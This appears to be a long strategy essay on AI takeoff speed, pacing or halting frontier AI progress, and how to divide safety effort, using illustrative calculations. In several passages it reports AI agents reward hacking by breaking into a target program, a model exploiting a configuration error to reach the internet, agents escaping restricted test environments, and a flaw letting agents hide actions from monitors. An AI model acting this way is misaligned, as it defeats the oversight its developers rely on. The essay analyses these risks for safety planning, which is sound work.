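The slope $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 if the chance of success is 50% and 0.01 if it is 1%, so the same small improvement is worth 25 times as much at 50%. Someone who starts from 1% has good reason to ignore small improvements and look for one very large one, such as a halt. At 10%, Karnofsky's minimum for the case without much effort, the slope is 0.09, and ordinary work is worth nine times as much as at 1%.

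His case for not being near the bottom has weak points. He considers the three main arguments for pessimism (that AI will outgrow its supervisors too quickly, that capable AI naturally develops ambitious goals of its own, and that attack is easier than defence) and finds each less than 50% likely. But the chance that at least one is right could still be above 50%. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, it would be 78%, though one of them being right wouldn't necessarily mean catastrophe.

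One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has also weakened since 2023. At that time, the best models learned almost everything by imitating human text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. He found this encouraging, because a model trained that way has few chances to discover that deceiving its supervisors can earn rewards. He guessed that things would get worse. In 2026, OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards for breaking into the program they were supposed to recreate, which is an example of what he feared.

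Partial measures also have to fail independently if they are to add up. Suppose three safeguards each miss a fifth of all dangerous faults. If they fail independently, all three miss the same fault in 0.8% of cases, but if they all miss the same faults, that figure is 20% and the second and third safeguards add nothing. The attack in July came close to the second case, because the 956 secrets that the agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for its security monitoring tool. In the study of automated researchers, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted the simulated conversations, graded them and looked for cheating, so a fault that Claude models tend to miss could pass every check. Using models from a different developer would make the checks more independent. Having people examine a random sample of the results by hand would also help, but it takes human time,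 which is scarcest during a fast takeoff.

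## Can progress be slowed at the stage where extra time is worth most?

People could also gain time by pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing its progress for a while, usually at a chosen level of capability. Ordinary gradual safety work, by contrast, has to fit into however long the takeoff lasts. Pacing also differs from the indefinite halt that MIRI wants, because developers keep building AI during the slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he still wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the next few years safely.

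If most of the gain in capability comes in the few months after AI takes over AI research, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length.

### What a late month is worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from the models of late 2026.

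Later models should be even better test subjects, and they can do more of the research. For illustration, if people must do or check half of all safety work, a month's delay allows up to two months of that work at today's rate. If that share later falls to a fifth, the same delay allows up to five months.

Governments and the public would also have more evidence to act on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction by two outsiders of the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, points out that regulation usually responds to events. It argues that the most useful time to draft regulation is when very powerful systems are already in use but AGI is not.

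A one-month pause is also hardest to secure late in takeoff. If progress is ten times faster than today, a company that pauses for a month gives up what would now be ten months of progress, and a rival that ignores the agreement gains as much. Outsiders also know least at this stage, since the most capable models may exist only inside the companies. By the time everyone agrees that AI has automated a particular kind of work, AI may have already passed a more dangerous milestone.

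### How much delay would be enough

Suppose automated research multiplies the pace of progress by $v$, and people want $P$ years' worth of progress at today's rate to take $P$ calendar years. They then need a total delay of

$$\text{delay} = P\left(1 - \frac{1}{v}\right)$$

With a tenfold acceleration, three years of progress would take 3.6 months, so developers would have to delay progress by a total of 32.4 months to make it last three years. The required delay changes little once the acceleration is large. It is about 29 months for a fivefold acceleration and about 34 for a twentyfold one, so a government could plan the delay without settling the disputes about the size of a software explosion.

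A leader can use its lead to cover part of this delay. Suppose its research has just become ten times faster, so that three years of progress at the old pace would take 3.6 months, and its nearest rival is six months behind on the same path. The rival will have made the same progress 9.6 months from now, so the leader can take 9.6 months instead of 3.6 without falling behind.

It could spend the six spare months all at once, studying the first AI able to do all of its research before using that AI to build a successor. It could also spread them evenly, advancing at 3.75 times today's pace, so a month's worth of progress would take about eight days instead of three. Or it could get through the first two years of progress in 2.4 months and take 7.2 months over the third. The last plan gives researchers the most capable AI to study and work with, but only after they have built two years' worth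 of new systems with hardly any time to check them. Since nobody knows where in those three years the danger begins, spreading the time out seems better, perhaps with a longer pause whenever tests find something alarming.

All these plans use up the whole lead, which covers less than a fifth of the 32.4 months. Few companies have even a six-month lead, so a slowdown of useful length requires most American developers to take part.

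If American developers slowed down, they might have more time than their lead over China suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts that lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and by using algorithms that Americans discovered, so they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down.

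Amodei believes that spending even "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the tenfold example, one extra year would spread the three years' worth of progress over nearly 16 months, and two would spread it over almost 28. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States might gain the first of those years alone but would need China's cooperation for the second.

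### What would start a slowdown, and who would enforce it

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt drew up separate plans for different levels of political will. The other proposals also need different levels of political will, since a company can carry out some of them alone while others need a law or a treaty.

Eth and Davidson want developers to put strong technical safeguards in place before automating AI research, and they want someone to watch for early signs of a software explosion. They warn that governments can't rely on counting chips for this, because rapid software progress would soon make computing-power thresholds obsolete. Governments would instead have to follow companies' research and test the most powerful models that companies use internally.

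In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for a slowdown, in case one ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

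Amodei went further in September and said the industry had to slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps, which can overlap. First, independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, those governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. His November essay turns the plan into principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

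The AI Futures Project ties its strongest measures to a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

| Proposal | What would start the slowdown | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Signs of a software explosion, or plans to automate AI research without safeguards | Developers and governments |
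| Employees' letter, July 2026 | A judgement that slowing has become necessary | The US government, as part of an international effort |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing further, since he wants it to start now | Companies with evaluators inside them, later governments |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Each large advance in frontier capability | A government agency, which could extend the wait |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder at the latest | The US government, through auditors inside the companies |

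### Ways to slow the research itself

The AI Futures Project describes four ways for the American government to slow progress. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the project treats as a stopgap. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, so they would keep earning money but couldn't train anything new.

A longer-lasting version would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the research done with the 25%. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be paying for discoveries its competitors got for free. But fixed shares add most of the extra time at relatively low levels of capability, when it is worth least.

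Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Amodei's waiting period works the same way, and Anthropic has begun trying a shorter one of 14 days. The rule's effect depends on how long each generation of models takes to train. The table assumes that each generation helps build the next, first with training runs of three months, roughly the present length, and then with runs of one month.

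| Wait after training | Days per generation, 90-day training | Days per generation, 30-day training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 30 |
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 104 | 44 |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposal) | 150–180 | 90–120 |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | About 365 | About 305 |

At today's training times, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes each generation only about 16% longer. If AI cuts training to a month, the same wait makes each generation almost 50% longer, and Amodei's proposed wait makes it three to four times as long. The rule therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, without anyone having to announce that an explosion has begun. It should also be easier for sceptics of an explosion to accept, because if they are right, it would delay progress only slightly. The slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because the previous generation can continue doing research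 during the wait.

A waiting period also gives people a chance to find out whether a new model is trustworthy before it is in a position to sabotage research or align its successor with itself. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from the wait once it has established that a model is safe to use internally, which is sensible because it puts the best AI to work on alignment first.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits risk directly, if officials could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. In the project's illustration, going from automated coding to AI that dominates top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover. Careful regulation might reduce that risk to about 40% without losing the lead over China.

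The suggested limit leaves little room for delay. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months. To keep it below 40% over 30 months, each company would have to keep its monthly risk below about 0.6%. Assessors probably can't measure such risks to within a factor of ten, let alone two. And because they have to use their judgement, a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are cruder but apply equally to every company.

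### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

In 2026 two leading companies did slow down, though for much less time than any of these proposals would require.

Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A better documented pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

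OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that their earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

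Eleven days was enough time to find and close holes in a network, but it could hardly have been enough to learn why models try to get through such holes, let alone to train a new generation that doesn't.

Anthropic's delay was longer and didn't follow an incident. The company postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, with over a hundred more to follow. Smaller research projects continued, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期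 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to start pretraining. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right relative to the gaps between competitors, but the delay is less substantial relative to how much AI is speeding up progress. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, three years of progress would take 18 months, so stretching it back to three years would require an 18-month delay. Six weeks is about a thirteenth of that, and the true fraction is smaller because the delay covers only pretraining.

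Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Such a pause limits misuse, but it doesn't slow research inside the company. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies only do that, the public will see less of what AI can do while a takeoff continues as fast as before. A waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research can have the opposite effect, because customers may get to use the model before it helps build the next one.

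Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the wait at his company, Anthropic, is 14 days. The difference shows how much a company feels able to do alone. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and investors want new models. The company says it may lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, who are meant to let companies trust each other's restraint. They are now in place, but their access is limited. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he reports that evaluators have not received the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports and audits would do much to constrain a company determined to evade them. Even if evaluators reveal that a company has broken a promise, someone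 else needs the power to stop it.

### Governments that don't want to slow down

Under Amodei's November principles, the American government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk or fails to meet the safety standards for its level of capability.

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. The newsletter writer Alberto cited both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concluded at the time that the slowdown wasn't going to happen.

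The two governments have taken smaller steps. The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence, which the big American developers signed, encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a conflict and would give officials a channel they could later use to negotiate, but it doesn't require either government to slow AI progress.

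A law became more likely in November, when Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Their leaders have called for a bill to address public fears about AI (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump could still veto it. If Congress worked as fast as California did on SB 53, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, after the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median dates for automated coding. Amodei recognises the problem and wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.

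### Less careful rivals

The most common objection to pacing is that careful developers will slow down while careless ones catch up. *Axios* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do. Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for this. While Anthropic prepared its delay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Freedom Bunker*.

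Companies can cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly. If they trust the same assessors, each can slow down a little, see whether the others follow, and then slow down more. But one defector could restart the race, and a company gains more by defecting the faster AI progresses. So it would help to make cooperation a habit before the fastest stretch begins.

On China, the AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if a Chinese company came close to overtaking. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so by racing they might hand superhuman AI to China almost as soon as they had built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave them with a larger lead when it matters. Amodei would also tighten controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express'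 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

These replies work for a delay of perhaps a year. They also make Amodei's third step harder, because China has less reason to join a slowdown whose stated aim is to keep it behind.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Another objection is that a pause could lead to a sudden leap in AI progress. If the industry keeps making chips while developers can't train larger models, developers will have far more computing power when the pause ends. AI researchers call this a compute overhang.

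If AI training paused for a year while the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its present rate, that capacity would be 3.3 times as large when training resumed. An increase of that size equals roughly half a year of progress at recent rates, so about half the time gained would be lost as soon as the pause ended. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed the same ratio, with six months gained now meaning three months lost later.

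The same pause would lose much less time during a tenfold acceleration, because half a year of progress would then have taken only about 18 days. The additional chips would also make later research about 1.4 times as fast, using the weights in Forethought's model. Three years of progress after the pause would take about two months instead of 3.6, so developers would keep more than ten of the twelve months they had gained.

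But those two months would be more dangerous than the 3.6 months they replaced, because people would have even less time to examine each new system. This is a reason to spread progress out instead of stopping and then going at full speed. A government could, for instance, gradually release the accumulated computing power for training, or slow chip production. The AI Futures Project worries most about overhang under a long international agreement, whose breakdown could set off a very fast takeoff. In its *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China guard against this by ensuring that each can destroy the other's computing power.

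### Slowing down too early

Davidson's takeoff model gives a subtler reason for caution. For a given difficulty of building AGI, a takeoff two years shorter goes with AGI arriving three years later. This is because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work attracts investment and speeds up research, so if it arrives late, everything after it is delayed too.

In the shorter takeoff, partial automation comes five years later and the takeoff lasts two years less. Which world is safer depends on how much more a year during takeoff is worth than a year before it. If it is worth 2.5 times as much, the two worlds are equally safe. Another reader of the essay on OpenAI's strategy thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the earlier, longer takeoff much better.

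OpenAI's strategy relied on this kind of reasoning. Altman thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon, after a slow takeoff, partly because fewer spare chips would have piled up. But as a commenter pointed out, nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Davidson's result compares worlds in which the technology itself differs, so it doesn't mean that a developer who hurries today will get two more years during takeoff, or that a government that delays AI by three years will lose two of them. A company that speeds up might only reach the dangerous stage sooner.

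The result does suggest that a delay before takeoff is a poor substitute for one during it. The AI Futures Project likewise expects early pacing to postpone automated coding but add less time to the takeoff that follows. Some of its members thought it was clearly worthwhile to begin aggressive pacing by the summer of 2026, while others thought doing so would make little difference.

They all supported starting a moderate trial immediately, because a government that waits for the ideal moment may change its mind or recognise the milestone too late. It would also be testing its auditors for the first time while AI was advancing ten times as fast as usual. The project's preferred trial is to reserve 5 to 20% of the companies' computing power for published safety research, starting with a share small enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of that share for capabilities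 research.

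## How should safety effort be divided when takeoff speed is uncertain?

Governments, companies and researchers have to choose what to prepare before they know how long takeoff will last. Planning only for Davidson's median of three years would be risky, because he puts most of the probability on takeoffs much shorter or much longer than that. A plan that suits a three-year takeoff may be useless if takeoff lasts six months.

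### Why the median is a poor basis for a plan

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 40% chance that it lasts more than five, which leaves about 35% for one to five years. In the simulations for Davidson's report, the shortest 1% of takeoffs last less than four months and the longest 1% last more than 28 years.

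Some of the very short takeoffs come from a possible jump in capability. Davidson tentatively gives a 6% chance that AI makes more than ten years' worth of progress at once somewhere around human level. The very long takeoffs depend on full automation being extremely hard. He found it difficult to make his model produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless full automation would have needed at least $10^{38}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times his median. He calls his probabilities "not robust", meaning that new arguments could easily change them and that they will probably look unreasonable in hindsight.

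Which strategy works best depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts less than a year, hardly any laws or security upgrades begun after it starts will be ready in time. A decisive act by a single developer is most feasible in this case, because a lead of a few months covers much of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts one to three years, investigators can find and fix faults a few times, and governments that have prepared a halt could still impose it. If it lasts longer than three years, most gradual measures have time to work, and beyond ten years, so do slow ones such as replacing old software everywhere.

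### Averaging over the possible speeds

A simple way to compare strategies is to estimate how much each would reduce the risk of catastrophe at each takeoff speed, then weight those reductions by the probability of that speed. The probabilities in the table below are Davidson's, and he gave the faster set for a much lower training requirement. All the other figures are invented for illustration. They are based on the assumption that a halt would reduce risk by 40 percentage points if governments carried it out, which they would do in 10% of the shortest takeoffs and 30% of the others.

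| Length of takeoff | Davidson's probability | Faster case | Gradual work reduces risk by | A halt reduces risk by, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 1 to 3 years | 25% | 30% | 8 points | 12 points |
| 3 to 10 years | 30% | 20% | 15 points | 12 points |
| Over 10 years | 20% | 10% | 20 points | 12 points |

With Davidson's main probabilities, gradual work is worth

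$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 8 + 0.30 \times 15 + 0.20 \times 20 = 11 \text{ points}$$

Gradual work is worth 11 points in the main case and 8.2 in the faster one. A decisive strategy has to be worth more than this after its value is discounted for the chance that nobody manages to carry it out. A halt worth 40 points, for example, would need a 27.5% chance of happening to match gradual work in the main case, and a 20.5% chance in the faster one.

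With the chances assumed in the table, the halt is worth 10 points in the main case and 8.8 in the faster one. Whether it beats gradual work depends on which set of Davidson's probabilities is used, and the difference is too small to decide between them. Someone who learned the speed in time and picked the better strategy for it would average 12.5 points in the main case and 10.2 in the faster one, so knowing the speed is worth about a point and a half.

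Gradual work is worth more if it starts early. Davidson gives a 10% chance that AI will take less than one year to go from being able to automate 20% of AI research to being able to automate all of it, a 30% chance of less than three years, and a 70% chance of less than ten. With the same invented reductions, gradual work over this period is worth 13.8 points, compared with 11 when the period starts at 20% of all cognitive work. The comparison is rough because the two periods also end at different milestones, but the 2.8-point gain is as large as the loss from moving to the faster probabilities.

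### Does gradual work get better with time?

The table assumes that gradual work achieves more in a longer takeoff. In the comments on MIRI's essay *The Problem*, Yudkowsky denies that a slower takeoff removes the basic difficulty. He compares AI to a dragon that will one day be able to burn down the city. Whether it takes a day or a decade to mature, its keepers can learn only while it is too small to kill them, and they must hope that the lessons still apply once it is large.

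He also gives a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the stage where researchers can observe a failure and the stage where a failure kills them. Twelve show up early without anyone looking, and researchers imagine another six and deliberately produce them in weaker systems. The last six come as a surprise. If a third of the researchers' solutions fail under those six changes, everyone dies. On this view, the reduction might stay at 2 points in every row, so gradual work would be worth 2 points however long takeoff lasted.

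One reader replied that safeguards should overlap, so that two thirds of them working would be plenty. If any one of several monitors can catch an AI planning something dangerous, the AI has to get past all of them. Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change at once, since machine learning doesn't usually produce that many abrupt jumps. He argued that if AI begins to plot against people well before it can overpower them, researchers can test which remedies work. He added that real companies would probably be far more reckless than the careful developers in his argument.

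The figure for the shortest takeoffs could also be too low. Another participant imagined a company whose AI workers, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, together do as much work in a year as about three million people. With a fifth of that labour devoted to alignment, the company would do as much alignment work in two months as 10,000 top human experts could do in eight years. If that raised the reduction in the first row from 2 points to 10, the average would rise from 11 to 13. But the participant assumed that these AI workers already tried hard to do the right thing on work that people can't easily check, which is a large part of what alignment research is supposed to achieve.

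So the average could be anywhere from 2 to 13 points, depending on who is right about what researchers can learn from weaker systems. That range is much wider than the gap between Davidson's two sets of probabilities. Experiments on whether alignment methods still work in the next, more capable model may therefore be more useful for choosing a strategy than better forecasts of takeoff speed.

### When one strategy damages another

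The calculation also assumes that the strategies are independent, so that a planner could pursue both and add up the benefits. Preparing a unilateral act breaks this assumption because it gives other developers a reason to race and to stop cooperating, as Critch argued. If the preparation halved the value of gradual work, the act would have to be worth 5.5 points just to make up for that loss.

Campaigning openly for an international halt doesn't threaten anyone in the same way, but it can still do damage. A participant in the discussion of *The Problem* supported well-executed attempts to change what the public considers reasonable, but warned that badly argued ones can "poison other efforts". Another described an advocate who told a sceptical audience that the newest AI had reached PhD level. The audience objected at once. The advocate had to admit that this was true only on narrow tests,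 and never got to correct the audience's own mistakes.

A contributor to the essay saw the opposite danger. If a public warning includes every hopeful scenario, readers may conclude that clever people have the problem under control, and optimism about gradual work would then weaken support for a halt.

Neither side gave evidence about how audiences usually react. The two concerns are still compatible, since a campaigner can call the danger extreme without making claims that an expert would immediately reject. A unilateral act is harder to reconcile with the other strategies, because it works only if it threatens other developers.

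### The best plan for humanity and the best job for one person

Even the better strategy shouldn't get all the effort, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose the benefit of each strategy grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. If gradual work would be worth $a$ and a halt $b$ with everyone working on it, the best share for gradual work is

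$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If gradual work has 11 points and the halt has 10, gradual work gets 55% of the people and the halt gets 45%. A halt may not follow this pattern, because half a treaty could be worth almost nothing. A small campaign would then achieve little until it became large enough to succeed.

The best plan for humanity can differ from the best use of one more person, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because one person can only change some things. So a 15% chance that alignment needs a great deal of serial time, the figure debated in the comments on *The Problem*, may not be reason enough for one person to work on a pause. One participant expected humanity to leave undone many things that would be worth doing, and someone who takes that as given may achieve more by focusing on the other 85% of cases.

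In a reply to a different critic, someone who had worked on *The Problem* made the best case for a moratorium. They favoured it because they were uncertain about what would happen and a moratorium "solves the most problems in the most worlds". They thought targeted measures suit people who know what is going to happen. On this view, a long pause is useful even in the 85% of cases where it isn't strictly needed.

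Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a long pause would reduce risk by 50 points if alignment needs that much serial time, and by 20 points if it doesn't. Its average value is

$$0.15 \times 50 + 0.85 \times 20 = 24.5 \text{ points}$$

and 17 of those points come from cases where people could have managed without it. Now compare two teams. One does technical work that lowers the risk by 0.1 points in the 85% of cases, which is 0.085 points overall. The other campaigns for a pause, and matches the first if it makes one about 0.35 percentage points more likely. If the pause helped only in the 15%, the campaigners would have to make it 1.1 points more likely. The reply thus makes campaigning look about three times as valuable, but whether that is enough depends on how far one team can move governments, which neither side estimated.

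In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A, which needs the most political will, to 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Although Plan A is far safer, he thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D, which assume limited support. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has some computing power to get useful research out of AI and prepare to hand further safety work over to it. Political work can still be worthwhile on his figures, since making Plan A one percentage point more likely at the expense of Plan E would lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points.

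Safety work can also be divided according to people's skills. In the talk *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, an alignment researcher describes the job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they end up in, while other people have to make it less likely that alignment methods come under great strain. The researcher doubts that the talk's plans are robust enough to meet the safety standards that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, would like companies to follow. A plan can therefore be a good use of one researcher's time even if it is too weak for society to rely on.

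*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests comparing whole routes to safety by how many conditions each depends on. It reports that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four scenarios and prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop AI development and then use it. The essay says this scenario depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways, but it also notes that the joint probability of the conditions matters more than their number. If the conditions are independent, a route with five that each have a 90% chance works 59% of the time, while a route with two that each have a 60% chance works 36% of the time. The halt has few conditions, but one of them is that rival governments agree.

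### Measures that help at any speed

Information security is the clearest example of work that is useful under either strategy. If takeoff is short, a thief who copies the leading model immediately wipes out its developer's lead. If takeoff is long, good security keeps dangerous models away from careless developers for longer. A halt also depends on security, because anyone who had already stolen a model could keep running it. In 2023, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* observed that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe put little emphasis on security, or on standards and monitoring. If that is still true, diminishing returns elsewhere are another reason to put more people on these areas.

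Outsiders also need to measure how much of AI research AI is doing, since the earlier warning is worth so much in the calculation above. Economic figures are a poor substitute, because a government that waited for a large economic effect could miss the whole takeoff. Davidson gave roughly a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work on AI research, before it is able to disempower humanity. Three trillion dollars is the value of only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

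Measurements help only if someone acts on them, so companies and governments should agree in advance on what will trigger a slowdown. If a legislature starts work when takeoff begins and needs a year to pass a law, it will finish too late in 25% of cases by Davidson's main probabilities and in 40% by his faster ones. A rule already in force avoids this delay, but it may slow harmless progress by mistake. The response to a first sign should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, with stronger measures if the sign persists.

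An off switch, meaning the practical ability to stop AI training and use, has support from both camps. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly agrees with MIRI that governments should make one a priority, though it disagrees somewhat with MIRI's call for a long halt. A company can also prepare for different outcomes within a single plan. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises such a plan for a responsible company under Greenblatt's Plan C, and notes which decisions should change if events don't go as expected. The roadmap is a very rough draft.

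### Signs that should move effort

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a list of things that would change its members' forecasts. Kokotajlo would expect advanced AI sooner if benchmark trends, especially METR's, continued or accelerated, or if AI companies' revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. He would expect it later if revenue only doubled or grew less. He most wanted a reliable measurement, every six months or so, of how much faster programmers work with AI.

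METR tracks how long a task can take a human before AI's success rate falls to 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have given up measuring it by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and test. By May 2026, METR was already calling its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that length. So the best-known measure can no longer show whether frontier progress is accelerating.

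Revenue has grown faster than Kokotajlo's upper threshold. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in December 2025. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Together, these figures are over five times the December figure. Even if the December figure should have been $30 billion, revenue had grown 3.5-fold with several months of the year left.

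These yardsticks, though, are better evidence of when advanced AI will arrive than of how fast takeoff will be once it starts. Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed within a year and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more. Three other signs are more directly relevant to the choice of strategy.

| Sign | Latest reading | Where effort should move if it persists |
|---|---|---|
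| The pace of AI progress doubles | 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, about the same as before | From defences that take years to adopt to an off switch and agreed triggers |
| AI speeds up AI research more and more | Nearly twofold at Anthropic in November 2026, according to METR | To pacing and to alignment research that AI can do |
| One developer pulls far ahead | A median of seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, up to June 2026 | To outside checks on the leader, and to agreements on how it will use its lead |

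The first two readings seem to conflict, but both could be right if AI's help kept progress steady while further improvements became harder to find. The index may also lag behind a recent change.

A faster pace needs to last before it justifies a large shift in safety effort. Kokotajlo's favoured explanation for the speed-up since 2024 is that companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning. They can't keep expanding it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards its earlier rate. He thought it possible but unlikely that the speed-up was the start of a much steeper rise. Waiting a year to find out would use up all of a short takeoff, so it makes sense to shift a little effort now and more if the faster pace continues.

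Suppose a planner gives equal weight to Davidson's two sets of probabilities and then sees a sign that is three times as likely under the faster one. The planner should now give the faster set a weight of 75%. With the invented figures, gradual work falls from 9.6 points to 8.9 and the halt from 9.4 to 9.1, so the halt now scores higher. But by the square-root rule, only about 2% of the people should move from gradual work to the halt, because a faster takeoff makes both strategies less effective.

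Political change can matter much more. If governments became twice as likely to carry out a halt at every takeoff speed, the value of a halt under Davidson's main probabilities would rise from 10 points to 20, while the value of gradual work would stay at 11. The share of people working on a halt would rise from 45% to 77%. Anyone deciding when to switch strategies should therefore watch what governments are willing to do at least as closely as how fast AI is improving.
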